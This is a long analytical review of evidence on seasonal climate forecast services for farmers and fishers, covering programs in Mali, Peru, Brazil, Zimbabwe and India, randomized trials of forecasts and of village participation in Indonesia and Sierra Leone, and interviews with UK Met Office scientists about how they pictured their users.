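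The assessors didn't measure harvests either. They reasoned that there would be no gain if farmers hadn't changed their decisions, and that weighing crops on every farm would take months. They found that the men who used the advice followed it closely when choosing varieties, and that their choices suited the rain that had fallen locally. The assessment is therefore good evidence of low use and fair evidence that users took the advice seriously, but it adds nothing to the 1980s evidence for the claimed yield gains.

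### Plows, oxen and permission to plant

Carr and colleagues think farmers made little use of the forecasts mainly because they were unable to respond to them, rather than because they distrusted them. Planting at the right moment requires a plow and animals to pull it. A household that owns neither has to wait until a richer one is willing to lend or rent them. Its members may also have to earn money early in the season by working in richer people's fields when they should be planting their own. By the time they can start, only the short-cycle varieties will ripen, and advice about the best planting date is no use to them.

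USAID's final report identifies draft animals and equipment as the main factor in who used the advice. In the far south and west of Mali, where farmers commonly sell their crops, 40–50% of those with the necessary equipment followed the advice. That is several times the general rate, which supports the explanation. Still, at least half of the well-equipped farmers there did not use the advice, so equipment was necessary for many people but often not enough on its own. Some farmers had trouble getting the recommended seed. Others may have had good reason to ignore the recommendation. Peanuts sell for the most in the hungry season, before the main harvest, so a farmer who grows them for sale may plant a fast-maturing variety regardless of the forecast.

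Women also had less authority to act on the advice. In the villages studied, they could not own land and farmed plots borrowed from their husbands or other men's families, who could take them back. In some places the household worked the men's fields first, which could delay a woman's planting by days. Women's choices of crop variety closely followed those of the men around them, which suggests that many women were not choosing freely. Much of what they grew was vegetables, which they watered by hand, but the program gave advice only on millet, sorghum, maize, cotton and peanuts. In two of the zones, some women volunteered that the advice was for men, including more than a quarter of both the senior and the junior women in one zone.

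Most of this reflects unequal ability to use a neutral product. A plow owner who plants on time takes nothing from his neighbor. The program was also designed around the users who were easiest to serve, with five crops and one man per village to read the gauge and pass on the advice. There is little evidence that anyone captured the program. Carr and colleagues report that the men in charge of the gauges were not sharing information with women, which comes close, but the one man whose reasons they recorded told nobody because he was worried about being blamed. The final report concludes that the program "benefits the already-rich" and that wealthy men would be unlikely to welcome a challenge to their authority. The second conclusion is a plausible prediction that these men would resist reform, not an observation that they had captured the program.

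Advice can also be more dangerous for people with fewer resources to recover from a loss. The Malian bulletins recommended a single cycle length for each crop, based on the most likely kind of season, which often had only about a 60% chance of occurring. A poor farmer who followed that advice might have been safer without it.

Researchers working with CCAFS found a pattern like Mali's in Kaffrine, Senegal, where they introduced a seasonal forecast in 2011. Some groups within the same farming community could use climate services and others could not. Vaughan and Dessai conclude that in many settings the strongest barriers to using forecasts are contextual or institutional.

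### Judging a famine program by later goals

Carr and Onzere argue that the program's designers wanted to get more grain into a hungry country quickly, and that senior men with their own equipment could change grain production fastest. Concentrating on these men made sense for that goal. The narrow group of users became a sign of failure only when aid agencies adopted other goals, such as helping the most vulnerable people cope with a changing climate.

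This is a fair defense of designing around easy users, and it applies beyond Mali. If a country needs 100,000 more tonnes of millet by October, spending the budget on households without plows will produce less millet. But the defense has weak points in Mali's case. The program's stated aims in 1982 referred to farmers and rural communities in general, so the idea that it targeted senior men owes something to hindsight. The users in 2012 don't quite fit that idea either, since junior men were generally the most likely to say they followed the advice. And the claim that the program achieved its original goal depends on yield increases that nobody outside the program had verified.

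The defense may hold for the 1980s, but it stopped applying when the emergency ended. The program ran for three decades, and it was still advising on the same five crops after the rains had partly recovered and the funder had changed. A provider may start with the easiest users and intend to reach the others later, but farmers whom a service never covered are unlikely to give feedback on it. The Malian staff met representative farmers every season and improved the product for them, apparently without discovering how few people used it.

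### Peru and Ceará

In Mali, people who could not use the advice mostly missed a benefit, but in Peru's fishery, some people stood to lose because others used a forecast well. El Niño drives away the anchovy the industry depends on. *Effective and Equitable Dissemination of Seasonal-to-Interannual Climate Forecasts* (Broad, Pfaff and Glantz, 2002) examines how people in the fishery used forecasts, or failed to, during the El Niño of 1997–98. Some had trouble getting or understanding the information, and others reacted in ways the forecasters had not intended. The prospect of a poor season gives a company manager a reason to lay off workers early and a bank a reason to cut its lending.

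A deckhand who understood the forecast perfectly could not have used it to keep his job. This is another case of unequal ability, since the companies did not need to seize anything, but it is harsher because some of their gain came from workers' losses. A total for the whole industry would not have shown the deckhand's loss. The paper concludes that anyone who claims a forecast benefits society has to specify whose welfare counts among workers, companies, consumers, regions and later generations.

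In Ceará, the Brazilian state where water users vote on releases from reservoirs, landowners and local politicians had long steered drought relief, such as paid work and water deliveries, toward their supporters, which is elite capture in the strict sense. *A Tale of Two Policies* (Lemos 2003) covers both the state's reform of drought relief and its use of seasonal forecasts. From the late 1980s, a reforming state government gave a role in distributing relief to local committees that had seats for community organizations, and it became harder for politicians to trade water for votes.

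The same government used climate information in a program that supplied farmers with seed. Officials released the seed when the state's meteorologists judged conditions right for planting, so farmers who depended on it could not risk planting at the first rains. This kept local bosses from controlling the timing, but it also took the decision away from farmers. If any elite gained control, it was the technicians, who had no obvious way to profit from it personally. Protecting a program from landowners evidently does not, by itself, give poor farmers a say in it.

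In *Adaptation Interventions and Their Effect on Vulnerability in Developing Countries*, Eriksen and colleagues (2021) reviewed published studies of internationally funded projects. They concluded that some projects had reinforced people's vulnerability to climate change, shifted it onto others or created new kinds. They gave four reasons: project staff understood too little about why people were vulnerable, participation in design and delivery was unequal, agencies relabeled existing development plans as adaptation, and few people questioned how the projects defined success. Unequal participation can mean that powerful people took over or that organizers never invited anyone else, so the review does not establish how common such takeovers are. It also cannot give a failure rate, because researchers choose which projects to write about and may scrutinize successful ones less. It does show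 that harm like that in Peru is not limited to one industry.

### The digital platform in Mali

The best counter-evidence on reach also comes from Mali. AICCRA, a project run by the international network of agricultural research centers CGIAR, sends rice farmers local forecasts and advice by WhatsApp, phone call, text message and radio. *Digital platform for scaling climate information services in Mali* (Diallo, Bengaly and Dossou-Yovo, 2023) reported that 233,000 farmers had access, 38% of them women. On average, farmers with access harvested 705 kilograms more rice per hectare and earned about $575 more per hectare. The report put the total benefit at 164,265 tonnes of rice and $134 million.

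Those totals come from multiplying the average gains per hectare, 705 kilograms and $575, by the 233,000 farmers with access, which gives 164,265 tonnes and $134 million. This assumes that every one of those farmers had one hectare of rice and received the full average gain, even those who never opened a message. If the share who used the advice was as low as in the older program, the true totals could be a small fraction of these.

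The averages also need a closer look, because Diallo and colleagues name no comparison group in their summary of the 2023 results. Without one, the farmers with access might simply have been better farmers. Later reports from the same project give more detail. AICCRA dates a randomized trial in three regions to 2021, and Diallo, Such and Dossou-Yovo (2025), in *Impact of digital platforms for disseminating climate information services on rice yield*, describe a design that assigned whole clusters of farmers at random. The reported gains changed considerably across reports. Diallo, Suh and Dossou-Yovo (2024), in *Adoption and Impact of Climate Information Services Dissemination Platform on Farmers' Yield*, gave separate figures for each channel, while a workshop report by Suh, Diarra and Dossou-Yovo (2025), *Digital Platforms For Inclusive Scaling Of Climate Information Services*, counted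 users.

| Published | Farmers | Share women | Extra rice per hectare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 233,000 with access | 38% | 705 kg, for access |
| 2024 | 412,038 trained and supported | 41% | 2,109 kg for adopting WhatsApp, 600 kg for phone, 608 kg for radio |
| 2025 | 427,155 with access | 41% | 1,600 kg, for access through WhatsApp |
| Late 2025 | 498,220 using the service | 16% | not given |

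A lottery can support a claim about what happens when a project offers farmers a service, because the winners and losers start out alike. Farmers decide for themselves whether to adopt WhatsApp, so the lottery alone can't support a claim about those who do. In the 2025 report, Diallo and colleagues list education, farm size, money from relatives abroad and off-farm income among the influences on adoption. As with the workshops in Burkina Faso, such advantages could explain part of the gain. Statistical corrections can reduce this problem, but they rely on assumptions that the lottery was meant to avoid.

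The income figures for 2024 are also hard to reconcile. Phone users gained about 890 CFA francs for each extra kilogram of rice, while WhatsApp users gained about 310. That gap would require very different rice prices for the two groups or a sharp fall in the phone users' costs. Besides forecasts, AICCRA supplied drought-tolerant seed, a fertilizer and crop management app, and the use of machinery. If farmers in the trial received some of these too, part of the gain came from them rather than from the forecasts.

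The reports support the claim that the project sent climate information to several hundred thousand people, including many women. They also give some reason to think that the service raised yields, if the trial went as described. They do not support the national totals, and the spread between 600 and 2,109 kilograms is too wide for any single figure to be reliable.

A smaller part of the project may better address the problems found in the old assessment. AICCRA set up local weather groups at nine sites, much like those in the original program, and trained 90 technicians. Diarra and Dossou-Yovo (2024), in *Scaling climate information services using the local group for meteorological assistance*, report that these groups reached 2,250 farmers and that 81% of them made decisions informed by climate advice. That is more than four times the rate USAID found in most communities. However, the project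 assessed its own work, and making a "climate-informed decision" is an easier test than using the advice and explaining where it came from. Still, if even half of those farmers would have passed the stricter test, close village-level support makes a large difference.

### Women's access in recent years

The two latest counts of women in the Malian project cannot describe the same group of people. In one, 174,116 women were receiving climate information by 2025, or 41% of all recipients. In the other, from the November 2025 workshop, women make up 16% of those using it, or about 80,000. That implies about 418,000 male users, but only 253,039 men had received the information. The counts therefore don't show that fewer than half of the women who received the information went on to use it, and the real share of women among users remains unknown.

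At that workshop, participants told Suh and colleagues that uptake improved when trainers used local languages and practical demonstrations, and when an extension agent or community leader helped farmers use the forecast to make a decision. They said poor internet connections and equipment shortages limited uptake. These are the impressions of 21 people, most from organizations that deliver the service, but they fit earlier findings. *Gender Responsive Rural Climate Services Literature Review* (2018) identified peer networks and communication technology as limits on women's access, but warned that there was little research to draw on.

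Phones can deliver climate information without going through the man who keeps the rain gauge, but only to people who have phones. *Assessing gender disparities in farmers' access and use of climate-smart agriculture* (2025), a paper from southern Tanzania, cites earlier studies in which women had less access to advice on digital platforms because fewer of them had the devices. AICCRA likewise reports, in a note on its work in six African countries, that women and men often get climate information through different channels. A noon radio program and a WhatsApp group can therefore reach different members of the same household.

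The content of climate services has changed less than the channels used to deliver it. CGIAR's *Making climate information services more accessible and useful for women farmers* still urges providers to cover women's crops, post-harvest work and market dealings, as well as the staple and high-value crops that men manage. Carr and colleagues gave the Malian weather service nearly the same advice in 2014.

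USAID's final report had recommended combining forecasts with programs that give farmers equipment, and AICCRA did some of this. It provided tractors, tillers, irrigation and other machine services to 17,165 farmers, 43% of them women. About 25 times as many farmers received the forecast. But for a woman who would otherwise wait for her husband's field to be finished, using a tiller in the right week may help more than the forecast.

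## Controlled trials of forecasts and participation

Using a lottery to decide who receives a forecast, or who gets a say, avoids the self-selection that made the results from Mali's WhatsApp users hard to interpret. Economists have run several such trials of forecasts but have rarely randomized participation in climate work, so the best evidence on participation comes from village development programs in Indonesia and Sierra Leone.

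### Forecast workshops in Zimbabwe

*Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) was one of the first attempts to measure what a forecast workshop does. It compared Zimbabwean farmers who attended workshops with others who had heard the forecast elsewhere, but it did not randomly assign farmers to the two groups. Patt describes how the study worked in a later article published by Tudor Rose, *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers*.

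The team held a workshop every year from 2000 to 2004 in each of four farming communities, inviting about 50 farmers each time. The farmers reviewed the previous season and described their own traditional signs for the next one. The researchers then presented the official forecast, which a regional outlook forum had issued days before, and took questions. Agricultural advisers discussed which varieties to plant and when. Farmers who did not attend could still hear the forecast on the radio.

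In two of the four communities, most of those who attended said they had used the forecast to change a decision, compared with about 10% of those who had only heard it some other way. In the other two, the people who came were unusually good farmers, and the researchers could not fairly compare them with anyone. The researchers had tried to invite a representative sample in all four communities, so better farmers may well have been more likely to attend once invited.

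To find out whether using the forecast improved harvests, the team surveyed 495 households in 2003 and 2004. They asked each farmer to estimate that season's harvest and earlier ones, and measured the harvest against the farmer's own past. In 2003, a dry El Niño year, farmers who had used the forecast did 3.6% better by this measure than those who had not, a gap that chance could easily explain. In 2004, when the rains were near normal, the gap was 18.7%, significant at the 90% level. If the forecast made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one survey in ten. Over both years the gap was 9.4%, significant at the 95% level.

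Comparing farmers' harvests with their own past harvests removes much of the self-selection problem, because a farmer who always does well shows no improvement. It does not remove differences that arise in a particular year. For example, a farmer who happened to have cash for seed in 2004 could both act on the forecast and harvest more. Farmers also estimated their own yields, and someone who has just told an interviewer that the forecast was useful may remember a slightly bigger harvest.

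A press release carried by NASA Earth Observatory (2005) makes the study sound stronger than it was. It describes the workshop participants as randomly selected and credits the 9.4% to attending a workshop. In the Tudor Rose article, the 9.4% is the gap between farmers who used the forecast and those who did not. If using the forecast caused all of that gap, and attending raised the share of users from 10% to 50%, in line with Patt's estimate of a fivefold increase, then attending would have raised the average harvest by a little under 4%.

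The workshops also combined a chance to ask questions, help in applying the forecast locally, and an adviser who knew about seed. Farmers said that asking questions gave them more confidence in the forecast, including the version on the radio. But a lecture with the same forecast and adviser might have worked nearly as well. The study is decent evidence that workshops help people use a forecast, but much weaker evidence that the farmers' own contributions were the reason.

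The team ran betting games beforehand with almost 100 farmers, and close to 60% of the women ended up with the best strategy, compared with just over 30% of the men. A project that fills its workshops with men may therefore not be choosing the people who will understand the odds best.

Workshops like these have since spread widely without much better evidence. Organizations have used one approach, Participatory Integrated Climate Services for Agriculture, in more than 20 countries. Reviews of it had been positive, but Abidoye (2024), in *Supporting farmers dealing with climate change*, notes that nobody had yet rigorously evaluated its impact. Abidoye compared farmers in four Malawian districts that had the program with farmers in four that did not. According to *Malawi*, a summary from the United Nations Development Programme, the evaluators used propensity score matching, which pairs participants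 with similar non-participants. Matching can account for traits that a survey records, such as farm size, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how keen a farmer was to try something new.

### A monsoon forecast in Telangana

Farmers in Telangana, a state in southern India, have to commit land and money before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, randomly assigned 250 villages there to receive a forecast, an offer of insurance or neither, and sampled five farmers in each. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, reports in its summary, *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, that the study included 497 households in 100 forecast villages, 248 in 50 insurance villages and 495 in 100 comparison villages.

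The Potsdam Institute for Climate Research in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the monsoon. It gave likely dates in mid-June for the first rains and predicted a dry spell after them, with continuous rain starting at the end of the month. Tests against past seasons suggest that the method is right about 73% of the time.

Before delivering the forecast in 2022, the researchers asked each farmer when they expected the monsoon. The forecast was for an average year, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The two groups should respond in opposite ways, so a single average across all farmers would have hidden both responses.

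| What the farmer had expected | Change in farm investment | Change in land planted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early monsoon | −0.08 SD (p = 0.256) | −22% |
| Average monsoon | none | none |
| Late monsoon | +0.31 SD (p = 0.001) | +21% |

SD (standard deviation) is a unit based on how much farmers ordinarily differ from each other. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the forecast had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant. The fall in investment among farmers who had expected early rain could be due to chance, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain the difference between that group and farmers who had expected late rain (p < 0.001).

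The evidence that farmers ended up better off is less solid. Food consumption per person rose by 7% (p = 0.040) and an overall index of welfare by 0.06 SD (p = 0.048), both just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Floods hit many of the villages in early July, and the farmers who had planted more did not earn higher farm profits. When Burlig and colleagues excluded farmers affected by the floods, profits moved in the expected directions, though J-PAL describes these estimates as imprecise. That analysis may be a fair guide to a year without floods, but farmers who plant more because of a forecast are also exposed to floods.

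The villagers had no part in making this forecast, but it changed what many of them planted. That counts against treating legitimacy as indispensable, though not against the milder claim that Cash and colleagues made. The researchers did try to make the forecast credible to farmers by partnering with a respected agricultural institute.

Burlig and colleagues had also picked the right thing to forecast, the start of the rains. They used historical data to show that its timing affects Indian harvests even when total rainfall is the same. Malian farmers in the 1980s and agricultural advisers in Tanzania in 2015 had asked for the same information. So a forecast can help people who had no hand in designing it, but somebody still has to find out what they need, from harvest records or by asking them.

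The main comparison groups farmers by what they believed rather than what they owned, so it does not answer the Mali assessors' question of whether farmers with plows and oxen gain more than their neighbors.

### Other forecast trials and India's rollout

Other trials have found results similar to Burlig's. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) counts six rigorous randomized trials and reports that farmers changed their behavior in five. In Pakistan, for example, farmers who received forecasts were less likely to spray pesticide or irrigate when heavy rain was coming. The exception was in Maharashtra, India, where farmers got up to a hundred messages a month, including market prices and crop advice, and may hardly have noticed the forecasts.

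The Commission's secretariat is not neutral, because it is based in a University of Chicago laboratory that helped with India's forecast program. The financial benefits it reports are modest, though. Estimates from four trials range from $5 to $141 per farmer, and one of the larger ones, a saving of $103 in labor costs in Colombia, is imprecise.

Small gains can still justify a forecast because sending one costs little. India's Ministry of Agriculture sent monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 2025, at a total cost of about $0.027 per farmer. If one farmer in a hundred gained $5 and the rest gained nothing, the average benefit would be $0.05, nearly twice the cost. An economist could call that program a success even if its rate of use were far below the 15% that made Mali's program look like a failure, though the farmers who gained nothing might reasonably disagree.

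The Indian program used a blend of AI weather models, which learn from records of past weather, and correctly predicted that the monsoon would stall on its way north. To make the wording of the messages clearer, the organizers held focus groups with farmers and ran A/B tests, in which different people get different versions of a message. This was consultation rather than co-production, because farmers helped with the message after others had chosen what to forecast.

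Nobody can yet quantify how this forecast affected those 38 million people. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry from a nonprofit that helped send the messages, describes a randomized trial with 2,058 farmers in 118 blocks (administrative areas) in the Indian state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 blocks got a text message and a recorded voice call, and those in the other 61 got only the text. PxD lists the trial as completed but has posted no results. The trial can measure only the effect of adding the voice call, because both groups received the forecast.

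An earlier trial may reveal more about who benefits. PxD's *Monsoon forecast dissemination 2024* describes sending forecasts to either 30% or 90% of farmers in a sub-district, with the share chosen by lottery. If farmers who weren't sent the forecast do better where more of their neighbors were, they are probably learning from those neighbors. Researchers in Pakistan found that farmers who had not received forecasts themselves adjusted more where a larger share of their peers had. Such sharing would help people an organizer never reached. It would also make an ordinary trial understate the benefit, because some of the comparison farmers would know the forecast too.

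Advice can add to the benefits of a forecast. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomized the rollout of a phone advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha. Farmers with access knew more, adopted more of the recommended practices and harvested modestly more rice. The Innovation Commission puts the average gain in profit at $4.50 to $13 per farmer, rising to $30 to $47 in areas that had too much rain. These gains are a small fraction of the income gains reported for Mali's rice platform.

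### Meetings and votes in Indonesia

None of these trials varied how much say people had. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports one that did, in 49 Indonesian villages. A national program, financed by a World Bank loan, paid for small works such as roads and water systems. Every village proposed two projects, a general one and one that only women chose. A village meeting normally settled each choice, but Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to hold direct votes instead and left 32 with meetings.

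The villages averaged 2,200 residents. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials, neighborhood heads or representatives of local groups. The votes drew an average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible, with men and women about equally represented. In both sets of villages, earlier meetings in each hamlet had drawn up the list of possible projects.

The share of villages that chose each kind of project was as follows:

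| | General project, vote | General project, meeting | Women's project, vote | Women's project, meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road or bridge | 59% | 61% | 47% | 32% |
| Water or sanitation | 12% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Irrigation | 24% | 19% | 12% | 29% |
| Other | 6% | 6% | 6% | 13% |

Involving nearly 20 times as many people made almost no difference to the kind of general project chosen. The women's projects seem to differ more, but chance could explain the gaps because, with 17 voting villages, each village accounts for about six percentage points.

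The location of the projects did change. Women's projects were more likely to go to poorer hamlets when women voted, and general projects moved toward less populous hamlets and ones nearer the village center. Location matters a good deal because villagers told Olken they would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favorite one too far away to use.

At the same time, the women's projects moved closer to the types that village leaders preferred, a shift of borderline significance (p = 0.096). Olken explains that the vote did not change the hamlet meetings where projects were proposed, and leaders may have dominated those meetings in the poorer hamlets. A poor woman could now vote for a project near her home, but perhaps only for one that a leader had put on the list. Consistent with this, the poorest hamlet was 19 percentage points more likely than the richest to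 propose a road as the women's project, though this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The effect on satisfaction was much larger. In voting villages, the share of people who said the project matched their wishes was 21 points higher, the share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher, and overall satisfaction with the program was 13 points higher. People were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labor, money or food to the work, but nobody checked whether they did.

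Most of the increase in satisfaction remained after Olken adjusted for the type of project, its location and whether it was the respondent's favorite, which suggests that villagers were not simply happier with better projects. The differences between men and women also suggest that the vote itself raised satisfaction. Both men and women were more satisfied with the general project, on which everyone voted. For the women's project, the increase came from women, while men, who had no vote on it, were about as satisfied as men in meeting villages. People in voting villages did not rate the president or their village head any higher, so the increase did not just reflect warmer feelings toward government.

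Bargaining over votes is an alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss. One village head persuaded people in Hamlet Four to vote for a project in Hamlet Five by promising to lobby the district for a road for Hamlet Four. If such bargains were common, the vote may have brought people real gains that Olken's survey could not detect because it was taken soon after the choice. Respondents in voting villages were 34 points more likely to report being lobbied, but Olken found no systematic evidence of payoffs.

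### Satisfaction and influence

An organizer who had surveyed these Indonesian villagers after the vote would have found them much more content with a road that a meeting would probably have chosen anyway. Their satisfaction was real, and it is a good result for anyone who thinks people should have a vote on what happens in their village, but it doesn't show that the vote changed the decision. To learn whether it did, the organizer would have to know what the village would have chosen without the vote. Olken's 32 meeting villages provided that comparison.

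Farmers in Telangana, by contrast, had no say in the forecast, but their decisions changed and their families probably ate better. A product can therefore improve without participation, and people can be pleased to take part even when their input doesn't change the product.

Neither experiment rules out that participation also makes products better. Users in the Greater Horn of Africa asked for rainfall totals and got them, and a forecast that farmers had helped design might have worked better than the one from Potsdam. To test that, a weather office would have to let farmers in randomly chosen districts decide what it forecasts, while serving the other districts as usual. Olken compared a broad vote with a narrower meeting, so the results cannot show what villagers would have thought of a project that officials chose alone.

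Satisfaction might not last, either. Olken warns that it could fade if people noticed over the years that the choices stayed the same.

### Community projects in Sierra Leone

Some advocates expect that taking part in a project's decisions will build a habit of participation that outlasts the project. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011), in *Reshaping Institutions*, tested this in Sierra Leone, where a program gave communities grants for local public goods and required them to involve women and other marginalized groups in running the projects. A lottery decided which communities got the program.

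Local public goods and economic conditions improved in the short run, but Casey and colleagues found no evidence of lasting change in how communities made decisions, how well people acted together, or how involved marginalized groups were. Communities received the grants and the participation rules together, so the early gains may have come more from the money than from who attended the meetings. The lack of evidence for lasting change is more informative about the rules, since their whole purpose was to change local habits.

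Before analyzing the data, the researchers wrote a pre-analysis plan, a public list of the outcomes they would examine and the tests they would run. They later showed that without it they could have picked results to support either of two wrong conclusions, that aid had improved local institutions or that it had damaged them. In *A pre-analysis plan example*, a teaching page from BITSS, a group that promotes open research methods, they add that a World Bank evaluation of the same program, which had no registered plan, found more positive effects. They could not tell whether selective reporting was the reason. Most assessments of climate services also have many possible outcomes to choose from, so a very positive or very negative assessment that had no such plan warrants a little caution.

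### Why the trials find less elite capture

Taken at face value, the Indonesian evidence suggests that elite capture is a smaller problem than the case studies imply. If leaders had been steering the village meetings for their own benefit, opening the choice to everybody should have changed what was chosen. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, came to a similar view of Indonesian welfare programs, using a field experiment and survey data. Relatives of formal village leaders were more likely to receive benefits in some programs, but the researchers estimated that ending elite capture entirely would raise the programs' welfare gains by less than 1%.

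Part of the disagreement comes from what people in Olken's villages wanted. A road was the first choice of 63% of the richest quarter of respondents and the most common first choice among both men and women. Irrigation came out ahead only in the poorest quarter, by 35% to 33%. A few leaders could have run the whole meeting and still picked what most villagers would have voted for.

The trials also covered programs with safeguards. The Indonesian village program had outside facilitators and set aside one project for women, and its founders had deliberately kept its meetings separate from a council whose members the village head appointed. Landowners in Ceará faced no comparable safeguards when they steered drought relief to their supporters. It would be a mistake to apply a figure from a program built to resist capture to a program without such protections.

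The timing of participation also matters. Olken's experiment changed only the final choice among projects already on the list. In Tanzania, the meteorological agency had settled who would run the program before the workshop began. A trial that randomly gave half of such workshops a vote at the end might well have shown no effect, because the agency had already made the important decision.

The choice of measure also matters because a total can hide individual losses, as in Peru's fishery. If a leader's cousin takes a place from a slightly poorer family, the total barely changes, but that family loses all of its benefit.

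Both kinds of research also have limitations. Olken notes that 49 villages are too few to detect small effects on which projects were chosen. Anthropologists may be drawn to places with a conflict to study.

People can benefit unequally even when the estimate of elite capture is small. In Mali, a household without oxen would still have had to wait to borrow some, even if a vote on the radio bulletin's content had been perfectly fair.

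## Interviews with the producers of climate information

To learn why an agency made one forecast and not another, researchers have to ask the people who produce climate information. These interviews cover the steps of the input chain at which a request becomes a technical specification and somebody accepts or rejects it. In Tanzania, for example, agricultural advisers told a government scientist that his forecast left out the start and end of the rains. An observer could record that request, and an economist could later have measured whether the forecast changed what people planted, but neither would have learned why the agency had made that forecast.

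### Better data instead of better decisions

In *Climate services promise better decisions but mainly focus on better data*, Findlater, Webber and colleagues (2021) analyzed 27 interviews with experts to see whether public-sector climate services were based on users' needs. They concluded that the services promise to improve decisions but concentrate on improving data. A weather office can improve its data, for example by forecasting for smaller areas, without knowing anything about the farmers there, but to improve a farmer's decision it has to know when she buys seed and what the shop stocks.

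Findlater and colleagues attribute three habits of climate service providers to the norms and institutions of climate science. Providers concentrate on products, such as a map or a website, and neglect the process of working with people. They rely on broad assumptions about what people want, although the services are supposed to respond to demand. They also put a money value on the product instead of checking whether anyone's decisions improved.

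Funding pressures help explain why providers fall into these habits. A provider can show a funder a finished map more easily than two years of conversations with a water company. Funders also like figures, and *Putting climate services in contexts* (Webber, 2019) describes a push to quantify the benefits of climate services to attract investment. A calculation that India's monsoon messages pay for themselves, for example, can justify the spending without showing what most of the farmers needed.

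Webber adds that climate scientists did the most to start the field, so much of the writing on climate services is about problems they know how to work on, such as observations, models and the scale of forecasts. Webber also co-authored Findlater's paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Twenty-seven interviews are enough to establish that experienced people see these habits and can explain how they arise, but not how common the habits are. Findlater and colleagues also say that social science is necessary for services that respond to demand, though no panacea. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing projects that employed social scientists with similar ones that did not.

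A more recent paper, *From Better Climate Data to Better Decisions Through True Demand*, starts from the same complaint. It draws on focus groups with 24 experts on German farming and forestry, and defines "true demand" as a need for information that would improve decisions if conditions allowed. By that definition, a Malian farmer without oxen may have a true demand for advice on planting dates, even though a survey of current users would miss her.

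### The users the Met Office had in mind

The UK's 2009 climate projections are a good test of whether contact with users corrects these habits, because the organizers arranged a lot of it. The projections estimate how temperature, rainfall and other conditions may change over the century, and the government, water companies and transport operators use them to plan. The Met Office, the national weather service, prepared them over seven years. The UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), an organization that linked scientists with decision-makers, ran workshops and an online survey. It then set up a panel of users who met the scientists every three months for three years.

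For *Mini-me*, Porter and Dessai (2017) interviewed 45 people about this work in the summer of 2013. Fifteen were Met Office staff responsible for the projections, 15 were scientists who had reviewed the projections or used them extensively, and 15 were UKCIP staff and government officials whose job was to speak up for decision-makers. Porter and Dessai coded the transcripts by hand and drew their themes from them instead of fixing the themes beforehand. The title refers to a miniature clone in the Austin Powers films and to experts' habit of assuming that users think as they do.

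| What Met Office scientists told the researchers | Number out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| They had academics and consultants in mind as users | 14 |
| They felt they had never met any real users | 11 |
| They knew of requests for plain storylines, more variables or single values | 6 |
| They thought the projections could be too complex for some users | 3 |
| They thought understanding users' needs was a job for UKCIP and similar bodies | 13 |

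Twelve of the 15 UKCIP staff and officials interviewed thought the projections should serve everyone from researchers to decision-makers. They said users wanted storylines a nontechnical person could follow, and single values to plug into existing procedures. Building engineers wanted data on wind and sunshine as well as temperature and rainfall, to work out how much energy a building would need.

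The Met Office instead supplied probability distributions, curves that show how strongly the evidence supports each possible amount of change. One scientist doubted that many users had asked for these and said "it was our judgment really". The reasoning was that a flexible product would suit everybody, because users could work with all 10,000 simulated outcomes or pick three. But a council officer who wants three outcomes has to know which three to pick, and the scientist conceded that this put the decision back on users.

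These scientists had some reason to believe they knew their users. UKCIP answered most questions about the previous projections itself and passed on only those it couldn't answer, so the Met Office heard from the people with technical questions. The user panel had a similar bias because it favored people who had used the earlier projections. Anyone who had given up on those projections because they were too difficult was unlikely to be on the panel, and researchers, water companies and other highly numerate members came to dominate it.

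Most of the scientists called the panel meetings valuable, but 10 of 15 also found them very confusing. Some panel members came once, others came every time, and some sent junior colleagues. UKCIP tried to help by sorting users into researchers, communicators and decision-makers, but only two of the scientists understood the scheme well enough to give examples. The scientists could not satisfy so many kinds of user, so they fell back on the ones they already knew, and three years of regular contact did little to change whom they pictured as users.

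Their incentives also favored scientific achievement. The Met Office's government contract called for "world-leading science" as well as advice useful for policy, and 13 of the 15 said they had to meet targets such as publishing in prestigious journals. Promotion also depended on a scientist's intellectual contribution. A new way to calculate probabilities could count toward all of this, while a clear storyline for a housing department probably would not.

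Porter and Dessai suspect that scientists also use such constraints to explain why they can work in only one way. They point to Dutch scientists who overcame similar barriers because they badly wanted people to use their work, even if that meant giving up world-leading science. So scientists can make a different product despite the incentives, but an organization that wants one every time can't depend on unusually dedicated staff and would do better to change what it rewards.

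The interviews took place four years after the projections came out, when opinion on how usable they were had already split. The scientists had a product to defend, and the UKCIP staff had a reputation for understanding users. None of the three groups consisted of ordinary users, so the evidence of what users wanted comes mostly from people who spoke for them. The counts also describe a single project. Agreement among 14 of 15 people is good evidence about that project, but a difference between six and nine would mean little, and the counts provide little evidence about weather services elsewhere.

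### From a worry about heat to a number

Scientists determined to supply what people want must still find out what that is. In *Reflections on a key component of co-producing climate services*, Vincent, Archer and colleagues (2020) describe an attempt to do so for water and agriculture in Malawi and Tanzania. They sought metrics that scientists can calculate and decision-makers can use, such as the number of days a year above 35°C. They tried open-ended interviews, a role-play workshop that drew on interviews, and two kinds of survey.

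The researchers had expected to "obtain" the metrics from users, but found that the two sides had to define them together, once the researchers understood the users' decisions. A scientist at the Met Office had described the same difficulty to Porter and Dessai. Users would say what they could not do, and the scientist had to work out why not and what would help.

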